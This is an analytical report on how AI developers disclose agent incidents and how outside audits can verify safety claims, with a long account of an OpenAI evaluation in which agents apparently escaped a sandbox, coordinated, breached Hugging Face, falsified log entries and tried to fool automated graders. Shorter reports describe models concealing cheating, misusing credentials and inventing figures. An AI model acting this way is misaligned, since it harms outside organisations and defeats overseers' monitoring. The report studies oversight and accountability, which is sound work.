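Anthropic took longer to notice its earliest breaches than OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, but it sent notices sooner once it knew, so a single figure for the delay would hide a large difference between the companies. Anthropic's earliest breaches went unnoticed for about three months or more. It then sent notices within three days and published three days after that, while OpenAI took 29 days to send its notice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI was searching far more material and had more incidents to sort through, but a company can send an affected agency a first warning before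 it finishes sorting.

Developers also don't always choose when to publish. In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the agency's consent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes the 13 days between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's announcement. Given the government's concerns about timing, that delay is poor evidence about OpenAI's candour.

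The delay in telling those affected matters more, because they often have no other way to find out. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Services Australia also seems not to have noticed in nearly three months. The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

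OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on critical safety incidents, including a part on external reporting. But the company had decided that the wiki takeover wasn't a security incident, so it had no standard for publishing an account of the takeover. After criticism, it promised to develop one.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, covers cases in which a model behaves in a way that conflicts with its intended goals, its instructions or its safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a possible case. Investigators from the safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. They assign each case to one of three tracks:

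| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need some technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including some in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders | No fixed time |

The process therefore starts when an employee decides to speak up, and senior safety staff then make a judgement. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, which suggests that the current criteria rely a good deal on judgement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and less frequent than ideal, because it often waited until it had several cases to report together. It now intends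 to publish cases even if it hasn't fully solved the problem behind them.

If OpenAI had put the Medicare breach on the framework's second track on 12 August, it would have aimed to publish by 28 August, nearly two weeks before it told Services Australia. But a breach of a foreign government's system would almost certainly go on the third track, which has no deadline, so the framework is strictest about the cases that are easiest to publish. Australian officials noticed the problem at once, and on 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked Services Australia whether the breach fitted the 6-day or the 12-day category and whether OpenAI was going to publish it. There are good reasons to have no deadline on the third track, since a hasty report can expose a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed. A separate deadline for privately notifying those affected would avoid that risk. Kwon told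 the inquiry in October that OpenAI had introduced immediate notification.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one case, a model had hidden mistakes in summaries of its work. In another, an unreleased model had inserted instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. A third model had used other people's credentials without permission and then invented the figures it couldn't find. None of the six reports covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month and which became public a week later.

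According to CNA, OpenAI told readers that the six reports were not comprehensive and did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents the framework covers. It may have been waiting for the Australian government. Still, a reader who judged the company's recent problems by these six cases would have got far too mild an impression.

OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the last six months, but one of them happened in October 2025. Either OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case, or it worded its description loosely. Each report would be easier to check if it gave separate dates for when the behaviour happened, when someone flagged it and when OpenAI decided to publish.

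Even with those dates, outsiders could check the timing of only the cases OpenAI published. They couldn't tell how many cases flagged by employees the safety teams had kept private. OpenAI could reveal that without describing any incident, by publishing the number of cases flagged each quarter and the number it declined to disclose.

### What the number of published failures measures

Developers can publish only the safeguard failures they detect, and they may choose not to publish all of those. The number of published failures is therefore the number of actual failures multiplied by the share that developers detect and by the share of detected failures that they publish.

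Suppose one company has 100 failures in a year, detects half of them and publishes 80% of those, or 40 failures. Another company has 400 failures, detects a tenth of them and publishes a quarter of those, or 10 failures. Anyone who ranks the two by published failures would conclude that the first company is four times worse, although it has a quarter as many failures.

The 2026 disclosures show how much the detection rate matters. On 22 July, Anthropic knew of no cases in which its evaluations had breached outside organisations. By 24 July, it knew of three. Its models hadn't changed, but it had started checking transcripts, available since April, for such breaches. OpenAI's discoveries in August also came from a review of old records. The surge of reports in the summer of 2026 therefore came partly from developers searching more, and we can't infer from it whether agents were misbehaving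 more often than in the spring.

Failures are also easier to detect when a model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's long-running model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around a security check. Anthropic inferred what its models believed from their written reasoning. If a model did the same things without explaining itself, its developer would find it harder to catch the behaviour and to show that it wasn't an innocent mistake. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent models that disclose what they are doing. If models learn to leave such plans out of their reasoning, the number of reports could fall while their behaviour gets worse.

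The number of known failures depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's statement of 29 September lists activity that affected four Australian government bodies, but two of these cases may not have been breaches. In one, according to IT-Online, the model tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material it downloaded appears to have been public. In another, OpenAI says it is unclear whether the information should have been accessible. A company that publishes such borderline cases will have a longer list than one that publishes only clear intrusions.

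If customers and politicians treat a long list of reported failures as proof of bad conduct, developers have a reason to look for them less. But if every report earns praise, a company could win it by steadily reporting mild cases. It makes more sense to judge a developer on each incident by whether it found the failure itself, how fast it warned those affected, and whether its first account proved accurate. By those standards, Anthropic handled its July disclosure better than OpenAI handled the Medicare breach, regardless of which company had more failures overall.

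Incidents that outsiders discover independently can help estimate what share of its failures a developer detects, and what share of those it publishes. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If outsiders found ten incidents at a company, and its dated records showed that it already knew about six of them and had published three, that would suggest that it detects about 60% of its failures and publishes about half of those. If it had published 30 failures in total, the true number would be around 100.

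The estimate would be rough, and it would be too low if outsiders and the company tend to find the same conspicuous cases. Outsiders would rarely find failures that never leave the developer's own computers. The public cases from 2026 are also too few for the calculation. In the German wiki case, OpenAI had detected the failure but not published it. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had made it public, which leaves open whether the company already knew. Settling that would require internal records of when its staff first saw the incident.

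## How a third-party audit works and how much confidence it gives

Under agreed rules, an auditor would see a company's internal records, including those on incidents it never published. When Brundage and colleagues proposed such audits in January 2026, hardly any had taken place. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first and placed it at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels.

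### What auditors would examine

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would examine hardware because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so a company that can't account for some of its computers' time may have trained a model it didn't mention. Auditors would use this evidence to assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that develop as people use the systems, such as emotional dependence.

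This wide coverage is meant to prevent abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges a whole company by one part. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways these happen. The auditor may test the best-known product while an internal tool has much broader permissions. The tested settings may differ from those in use, or the settings may change a week later. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out many steps. And a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed.

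Auditors need non-public information partly because some models are never released, so tests of public products can't cover them. Developers may also publish less about their safeguards as misuse grows. And as models become more capable, they may deliberately do badly on tests, which is hard to detect from their answers alone.

A company's own staff already have this access, but they also have reasons to reach convenient conclusions. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management.

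### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor at a higher AI Assurance Level, or AAL, sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, key staff, written attestations | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may have undisclosed systems or be hiding something |
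| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, decision and incident records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
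| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, remote attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them and rely heavily on written attestations, which are the company's formal statements that certain facts are true. In some other industries, this would not count as an audit. The auditors can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents.

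AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They can detect carelessness and catch a company that published only its best test results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors would catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on the auditors' findings when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for cases in which the auditor must assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

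They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for every developer whose models are within a year of the best. It matched the best existing practice, so companies could start immediately. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier, who would build the riskiest systems first, because it relies less on the company's own statements and covers more of the company. They didn't recommend the top two levels because nobody could yet carry them out. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

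The recommendation is practical, but neither of the recommended levels can rule out deliberate deception, which is what a distrustful reader would most want ruled out. Redwood Research's verdict on OpenAI's account of its graders depended heavily on whether readers assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade them. An AAL-2 audit would give distrustful readers much better evidence, but they would still have to assume that the developer was basically honest.

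### Checking a claim about network access

Suppose a developer states, "Our coding agents have no open-ended network access." An auditor first has to make this claim specific enough to test. The auditor and developer might agree that it covers every machine where employees run coding agents, and that agents on those machines can reach only destinations that are on a written list or that a person has approved.

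The auditor starts with document review because it takes little effort and helps show where to look next. The auditor reads the network policy, the list of approved destinations and the record of exceptions. These documents alone could disprove the claim if, for instance, the list approves whole categories of websites or one team has a permanent exemption. Otherwise they prove little, because documents describe a system as its designers intended it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identifies this limit of document reviews.

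Interviews can show where practice departs from the policy. The auditor might ask engineers what they do when an agent needs a website that isn't on the list, then ask one of them to demonstrate it on screen. Brundage and colleagues include such walkthroughs and even casual conversations among the forms of access a company can offer. But employees may be afraid to speak, and honest ones can be wrong, as Anthropic was about internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations.

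To inspect the live configuration, the auditor reads the settings on machines in use and compares them with the policy. The auditor should choose the machines from a complete inventory, preferably at short notice. If the developer chooses, it may show its best-configured machines, even without meaning to deceive. The completeness of the inventory matters as much as who chooses, because the auditor can't pick a forgotten server that isn't listed. Even correct settings show only what should happen when an agent tries to connect, because the software that applies them may have a fault.

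### What a thousand clean logs prove

Auditors can check what agents did by reading their logs. Suppose employees ran a million agent sessions last year, and auditors read the logs of 1,000 sessions chosen at random and find no unapproved connections. The true violation rate could still be above zero, but the auditors can use simple arithmetic to calculate a limit on how high it is likely to be.

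If a share p of all sessions contain a violation, the chance that n random sessions are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 1,000 sampled sessions are clean, the bound is 0.3%, or up to about 3,000 sessions with violations in a million.

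This assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they notice only 80%, they notice violations at a rate of 0.8p, so 0.8p ≈ 3/n and the bound rises to 0.375%, or about 3,750 sessions in a million. Auditors can estimate the share reviewers notice by slipping known violations into the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

Finding one violation among the 1,000 logs would raise the original bound only to about 0.47%, but it would disprove the claim as stated.

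Random samples are good at finding common faults, such as a wrong setting on many laptops, but poor at finding rare ones. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six. An AI system could read every log instead. If it had an 80% chance of detecting each of two violations, and its mistakes were independent, it would miss both only 4% of the time. But its mistakes may well not be independent, because a system that doesn't recognise a particular kind of violation will probably miss every example of it.

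The rule of three also depends on how the auditors get the logs. If the developer picks the sample, the rule gives no bound. Even if half of the million sessions contained violations, the developer would have 500,000 clean logs to choose from. To prevent this, the developer should hand over a list of all sessions before the auditors draw their sample. Brundage and colleagues mention random sampling of logs as a protection against selective disclosure, but only for the highest levels of assurance. AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative.

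The sessions must also be independent. If all 1,000 came from 50 randomly chosen laptops, and each laptop's settings determined whether its sessions broke the rule, the auditors would in effect have a sample of 50. The bound on the share of faulty laptops would be about 6%.

Missing logs can weaken the result even more. If 5% of the million sessions left no log, the auditors know nothing about those 50,000. In the worst case, all of them contained violations, and the bound rises to about 53,000 in the million, however carefully the reviewers read the rest. A log can also omit a connection. Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing the agents' logs with records from the company's network equipment, which a different system produces.

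### Repeating tests and watching for changes

Clean logs can't show that the agents were unable to connect, because they may never have tried. An auditor can find out by repeating the developer's test of its network controls on machines the auditor has picked. As with the test of Codex, the auditor needs to check that the same request succeeds when the controls are off. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a test often reveals mistakes in the original. It also warns that the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full details of the original procedure, which can be hard to get. That is a serious obstacle when testing how a model behaves, but less of one here, because a network block should give the same result whichever model is running.

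The auditor can then go beyond the developer's test and hire security experts to look for a way out. If they find one, the claim is false. If they don't, a more determined or better-funded attacker might still succeed, as Brundage and colleagues caution.

All of these checks cover only the period up to the audit, and someone could add a website to the approved list an hour after the auditor leaves. With continuous monitoring, software compares the current settings with those the auditor examined and raises an alert when they differ. The audit finding then lapses, or carries a warning until someone reviews the change. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change, with automatic monitoring for settings, a review after an event such as a new training run, and a yearly or half-yearly review of how the company makes decisions.

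Experts don't agree on how big a change should trigger a new review, and people would soon ignore a monitor that reports every trivial edit. The monitor also runs on the developer's machines, and AAL-3 auditors have to assume that it works as intended. AAL-4's remote attestation and tamper-evident logs are partly meant to remove that assumption. A simpler option is to embed evaluators in the company with at least the access that ordinary employees have. US regulators do something similar at nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

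An AAL-2 auditor who got good results from every method might report that 40 laptops the auditor chose blocked unapproved connections in May, and that 1,000 randomly selected logs from March to May contained no such connections. The report might also state that the audit did not cover the training clusters.

### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum published its report in August 2025, five months before the audit proposal. The report covers the assessment of dangerous capabilities and safeguards in the most advanced models, and explicitly leaves out broader auditing and compliance with regulations. It describes approaches that the Forum's member companies use or are considering.

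The report describes three functions for third-party assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods, or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision. In robustness work, they test the developer's conclusions with their own methods or try to defeat its safeguards. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff to the developer's internal testing. Supplementation involves little or no verification, so a developer that says it "worked with third parties" may not have had any of its claims checked.

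The two documents differ most on access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want the access to be deep enough to convince a sceptic. They want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

An assessor with the minimum information could confirm that a developer's network test was sound, but couldn't look for machines that the developer had left out. The industry's version is therefore poorly suited to checking claims about a whole company, though it may be enough for a claim about one model.

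The industry report tells reviewers to look for errors of reasoning, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A company would make that mistake if it cited 1,000 clean logs as proof that no violations had occurred.

### Auditors on the company's payroll

Many large companies have an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could set one up, partly in response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages serious risks adequately.

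One scheme divides audits into those of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to get around safeguards, while findings about governance last longest. A claim about network access belongs in the systems group, where auditors can largely use ordinary IT and security skills. By one estimate, major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases between visits.

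Internal auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, and they could inspect the agents' network settings every week. But the company employs them, and outsiders usually don't see their findings. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the concern about independence and favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls how much each sees.

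Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit alone is independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. That seems right, since a customer who doubts the company's statement about its agents has little more reason to believe its internal auditors. But a board that wants to know whether the statement is true would learn a lot from those auditors. They could also make an outside audit cheaper by keeping good records for the outside auditor to spot-check.

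### Objections to audits

Developers worry about security because giving auditors access to model weights, unpublished research or a full list of network rules creates another way for these to leak. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI company could have auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops, split the most sensitive material between them, and hold them legally liable for leaks. Brundage and colleagues also hope for technical solutions, such as cryptography that can prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps both the model and the tests secret, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The ordinary precautions are probably good enough for reading settings and logs on site, but they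 are less convincing for AAL-3, which would give outsiders full access to every model for years.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Large developers could easily afford this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product. They suggest automating parts of the work and reserving the expensive levels for the greatest risks. They also want all leading developers to take part, so that careful companies don't bear costs that their rivals avoid.

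A shortage of auditors may limit audits more than a shortage of money. The authors estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. They hope to recruit academics and security firms, but warn that auditors will cut corners if demand grows too fast. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and could gain from more demand, so their warnings deserve more weight than their enthusiasm for audits.

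A third objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The Frontier Model Forum says that technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities don't exist, which makes results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues agree that no audit criteria are both detailed enough and widely accepted. They propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. In the meantime, auditors can judge companies against the companies' own policies, the law and good industry practice. The lack of standards matters more for some parts of an audit than for others. An auditor can find out whether agents can reach unapproved websites without an agreed standard, but needs one to say whether the list of approved websites is too long.

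Finally, an audit can make people more confident than they should be. Financial auditors have struggled with this for decades, because the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Some auditors have also had a financial reason to avoid looking closely. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh report could have lost Andersen a very profitable client.

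Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and when the findings expire. They would also limit auditors' financial ties to the companies they examine. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits, but say there is too little evidence to choose between them. As long as companies hire and pay their own auditors, even an auditor who words a report carefully may want to be hired again.

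The labels could also mislead people. Customers may see "AAL-1" in a sales brochure and take it for a certificate of safety, even though the auditors spent three weeks on one product and accepted most of what the company told them.

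## What outside investigators found with access to company records

In summer 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read some of its internal records of its agents breaking into another company's systems. The researchers' report and OpenAI's own account both appeared on 26 August, so readers can compare them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could attack computer systems. One was an internal research model that it never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that they wouldn't hide what the models could do. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. From 8 July, agents got out of the sandbox, coordinated on an improvised message board, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

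Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own research systems on 19 July, on 20 July connected it with the announcement, and made a public statement on 21 July. The two companies had found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The case against OpenAI's agents therefore doesn't depend only on records that OpenAI controls.

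### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. Both organisations published the report, but the two copies describe a single investigation, so they don't corroborate each other. In METR's copy, Wijk and colleagues add that Greenblatt was working for METR as a contractor.

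On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack worked, but not how many agents were involved or what the rest were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts, and they ended up with about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from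 the board.

Wijk and colleagues then checked whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although most of the transcripts lacked small parts. This is a good check because a developer that left out some agents would also have to remove their messages to avoid detection. It doesn't rule out deception, since OpenAI supplied both sets of records. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this.

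The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they analysed it with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. Using another developer's model might have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

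### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not include checking its claims. OpenAI drew on their investigation when writing the report, so where the two agree, their findings are not entirely independent.

| Point | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | Mainly the internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part | About 95% internal model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
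| Role of impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved | Agents that went looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task |
| Reason for attacking Hugging Face | To find solutions to the tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked |
| Tampering with records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests |
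| Whom the agents wanted to deceive | The automated graders, with little evidence of attempts to deceive people | The automated scorer, in every case they saw |

According to the outside report, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At the attack's height, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined in quickly, even though they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. That rate can't be applied to OpenAI's agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands of agents it had launched in these tests never used the board.

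The disagreement about the agents' motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were looking for solutions, keeping solutions out of their reach would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to fool the scorer, OpenAI would have to change how it scores tasks or how it trains models to respond when a task can't be done. The outside investigators' account, that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, is more convincing because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and so had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. The investigators could follow this reasoning in the transcripts. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to trick the evaluator, so the two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis.

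The two statements about tampering are harder to reconcile. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read logs other than the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI had missed the small tests. Somebody would have to compare the two sets of records to find out. The answer matters because nearly every method of checking what an agent did relies on logs. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out subtler changes they had missed, which is a reason for developers to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

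### What readers know only from OpenAI

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct come from its own report. It says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, added protections and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

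OpenAI had little reason to invent any of this, so readers can probably trust it, but the explanation that comes with it calls for more caution. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant it was. This makes the decision to resume testing look like a failure of communication rather than a risk managers knowingly took. The explanation may well be accurate, but checking it would take internal messages from those days and interviews with the people who made the decision.

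The outside investigators' agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded events in May and after 13 July. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, not to investigate on behalf of the public.

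METR has proposed a much fuller investigation, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause by asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations to give the public basic facts sooner.

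The August investigation was one of these narrower ones. It covered most of the first set of questions, but not whether the agents would have gone further, and it did not cover root causes. OpenAI looked into root causes itself by reviewing training records. It found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had all increased in training runs that contributed to the internal model, partly because training had rewarded them. This explanation fits what the investigators saw, but no outsider has checked it against the training data. The one redaction that OpenAI required in the investigators' section on the models concerned how the internal model was trained and used.

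### Which safety claims the incident contradicts

The Hugging Face breach does not discredit everything OpenAI had said about its agents' limits, because much of it concerned other environments. The May post on Codex and the 20 July assurance about the long-running model did not cover cybersecurity evaluations, so the incident contradicts neither. Still, OpenAI published the July post on the same day it linked its agents to the breach, and readers would have been much better informed if the post had mentioned evaluations.

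Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Its *Scheming research* records that on 9 July it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That same week, GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the message board and took part in the attack. These events don't refute Apollo's finding, which was a comparison with other models in Apollo's own tests. They do show that readers can infer little from such a finding about what a model will do in an environment with a faulty sandbox and an impossible task.

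One heading in OpenAI's August report is within scope. It describes evaluations like ExploitGym as having been "conducted in a secure environment". The pages that follow it show that the environment was not secure, so the heading is accurate only as a description of what OpenAI intended.

OpenAI also claims that its production safeguards, which the tests had switched off or never included, would have caught the problem. After the incident, it found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The incident is not evidence for or against these claims, because the safeguards weren't in place. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many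 runs they covered. The outside investigators had also agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards are.

### From testing models to examining companies

Most earlier outside reviews examined models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, shortly before the incident. OpenAI let it query two versions of the model, read the model's raw reasoning, and see updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR had also reviewed an Anthropic risk report, one of the few reviews to examine a company's reasoning as well as its model.

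Apollo's record includes 16 entries since August 2024, mostly on OpenAI models. In one, from February 2026, it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its willingness to decline makes the assessments it does give more credible.

After the summer's incidents, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing an almost finished model was no longer enough, for three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise inside the company, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

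METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to study how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They read internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff. They found flaws that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards.

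This pilot appears to be the only embedded evaluation with published findings by early December 2026. METR and Redwood published a broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. The summary describes the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review.

The rules for outside assessments at OpenAI have varied on what the company can remove from a report and what the assessors can tell readers about the removals.

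| Work | What OpenAI could remove | What assessors could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole post | That OpenAI had this power |
| METR and Redwood's study of monitoring, July–August | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| The Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions |
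| Apollo's pilot, agreed in November | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

The right to describe redactions matters because readers who know that nothing important is missing can take a report more or less at face value. If the assessors have to stay silent, a mild report could mean either that they found little or that OpenAI removed the worst findings. Even the Hugging Face terms left OpenAI some influence, because the investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their text in response to the company's comments. A reader of the copy posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial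 freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists the terms thezvi quotes from OpenAI and the assessors, along with his own account of the limits.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Four months; specific claims, models and periods |
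| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Checkpoints, records of training and test attempts, and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second, broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
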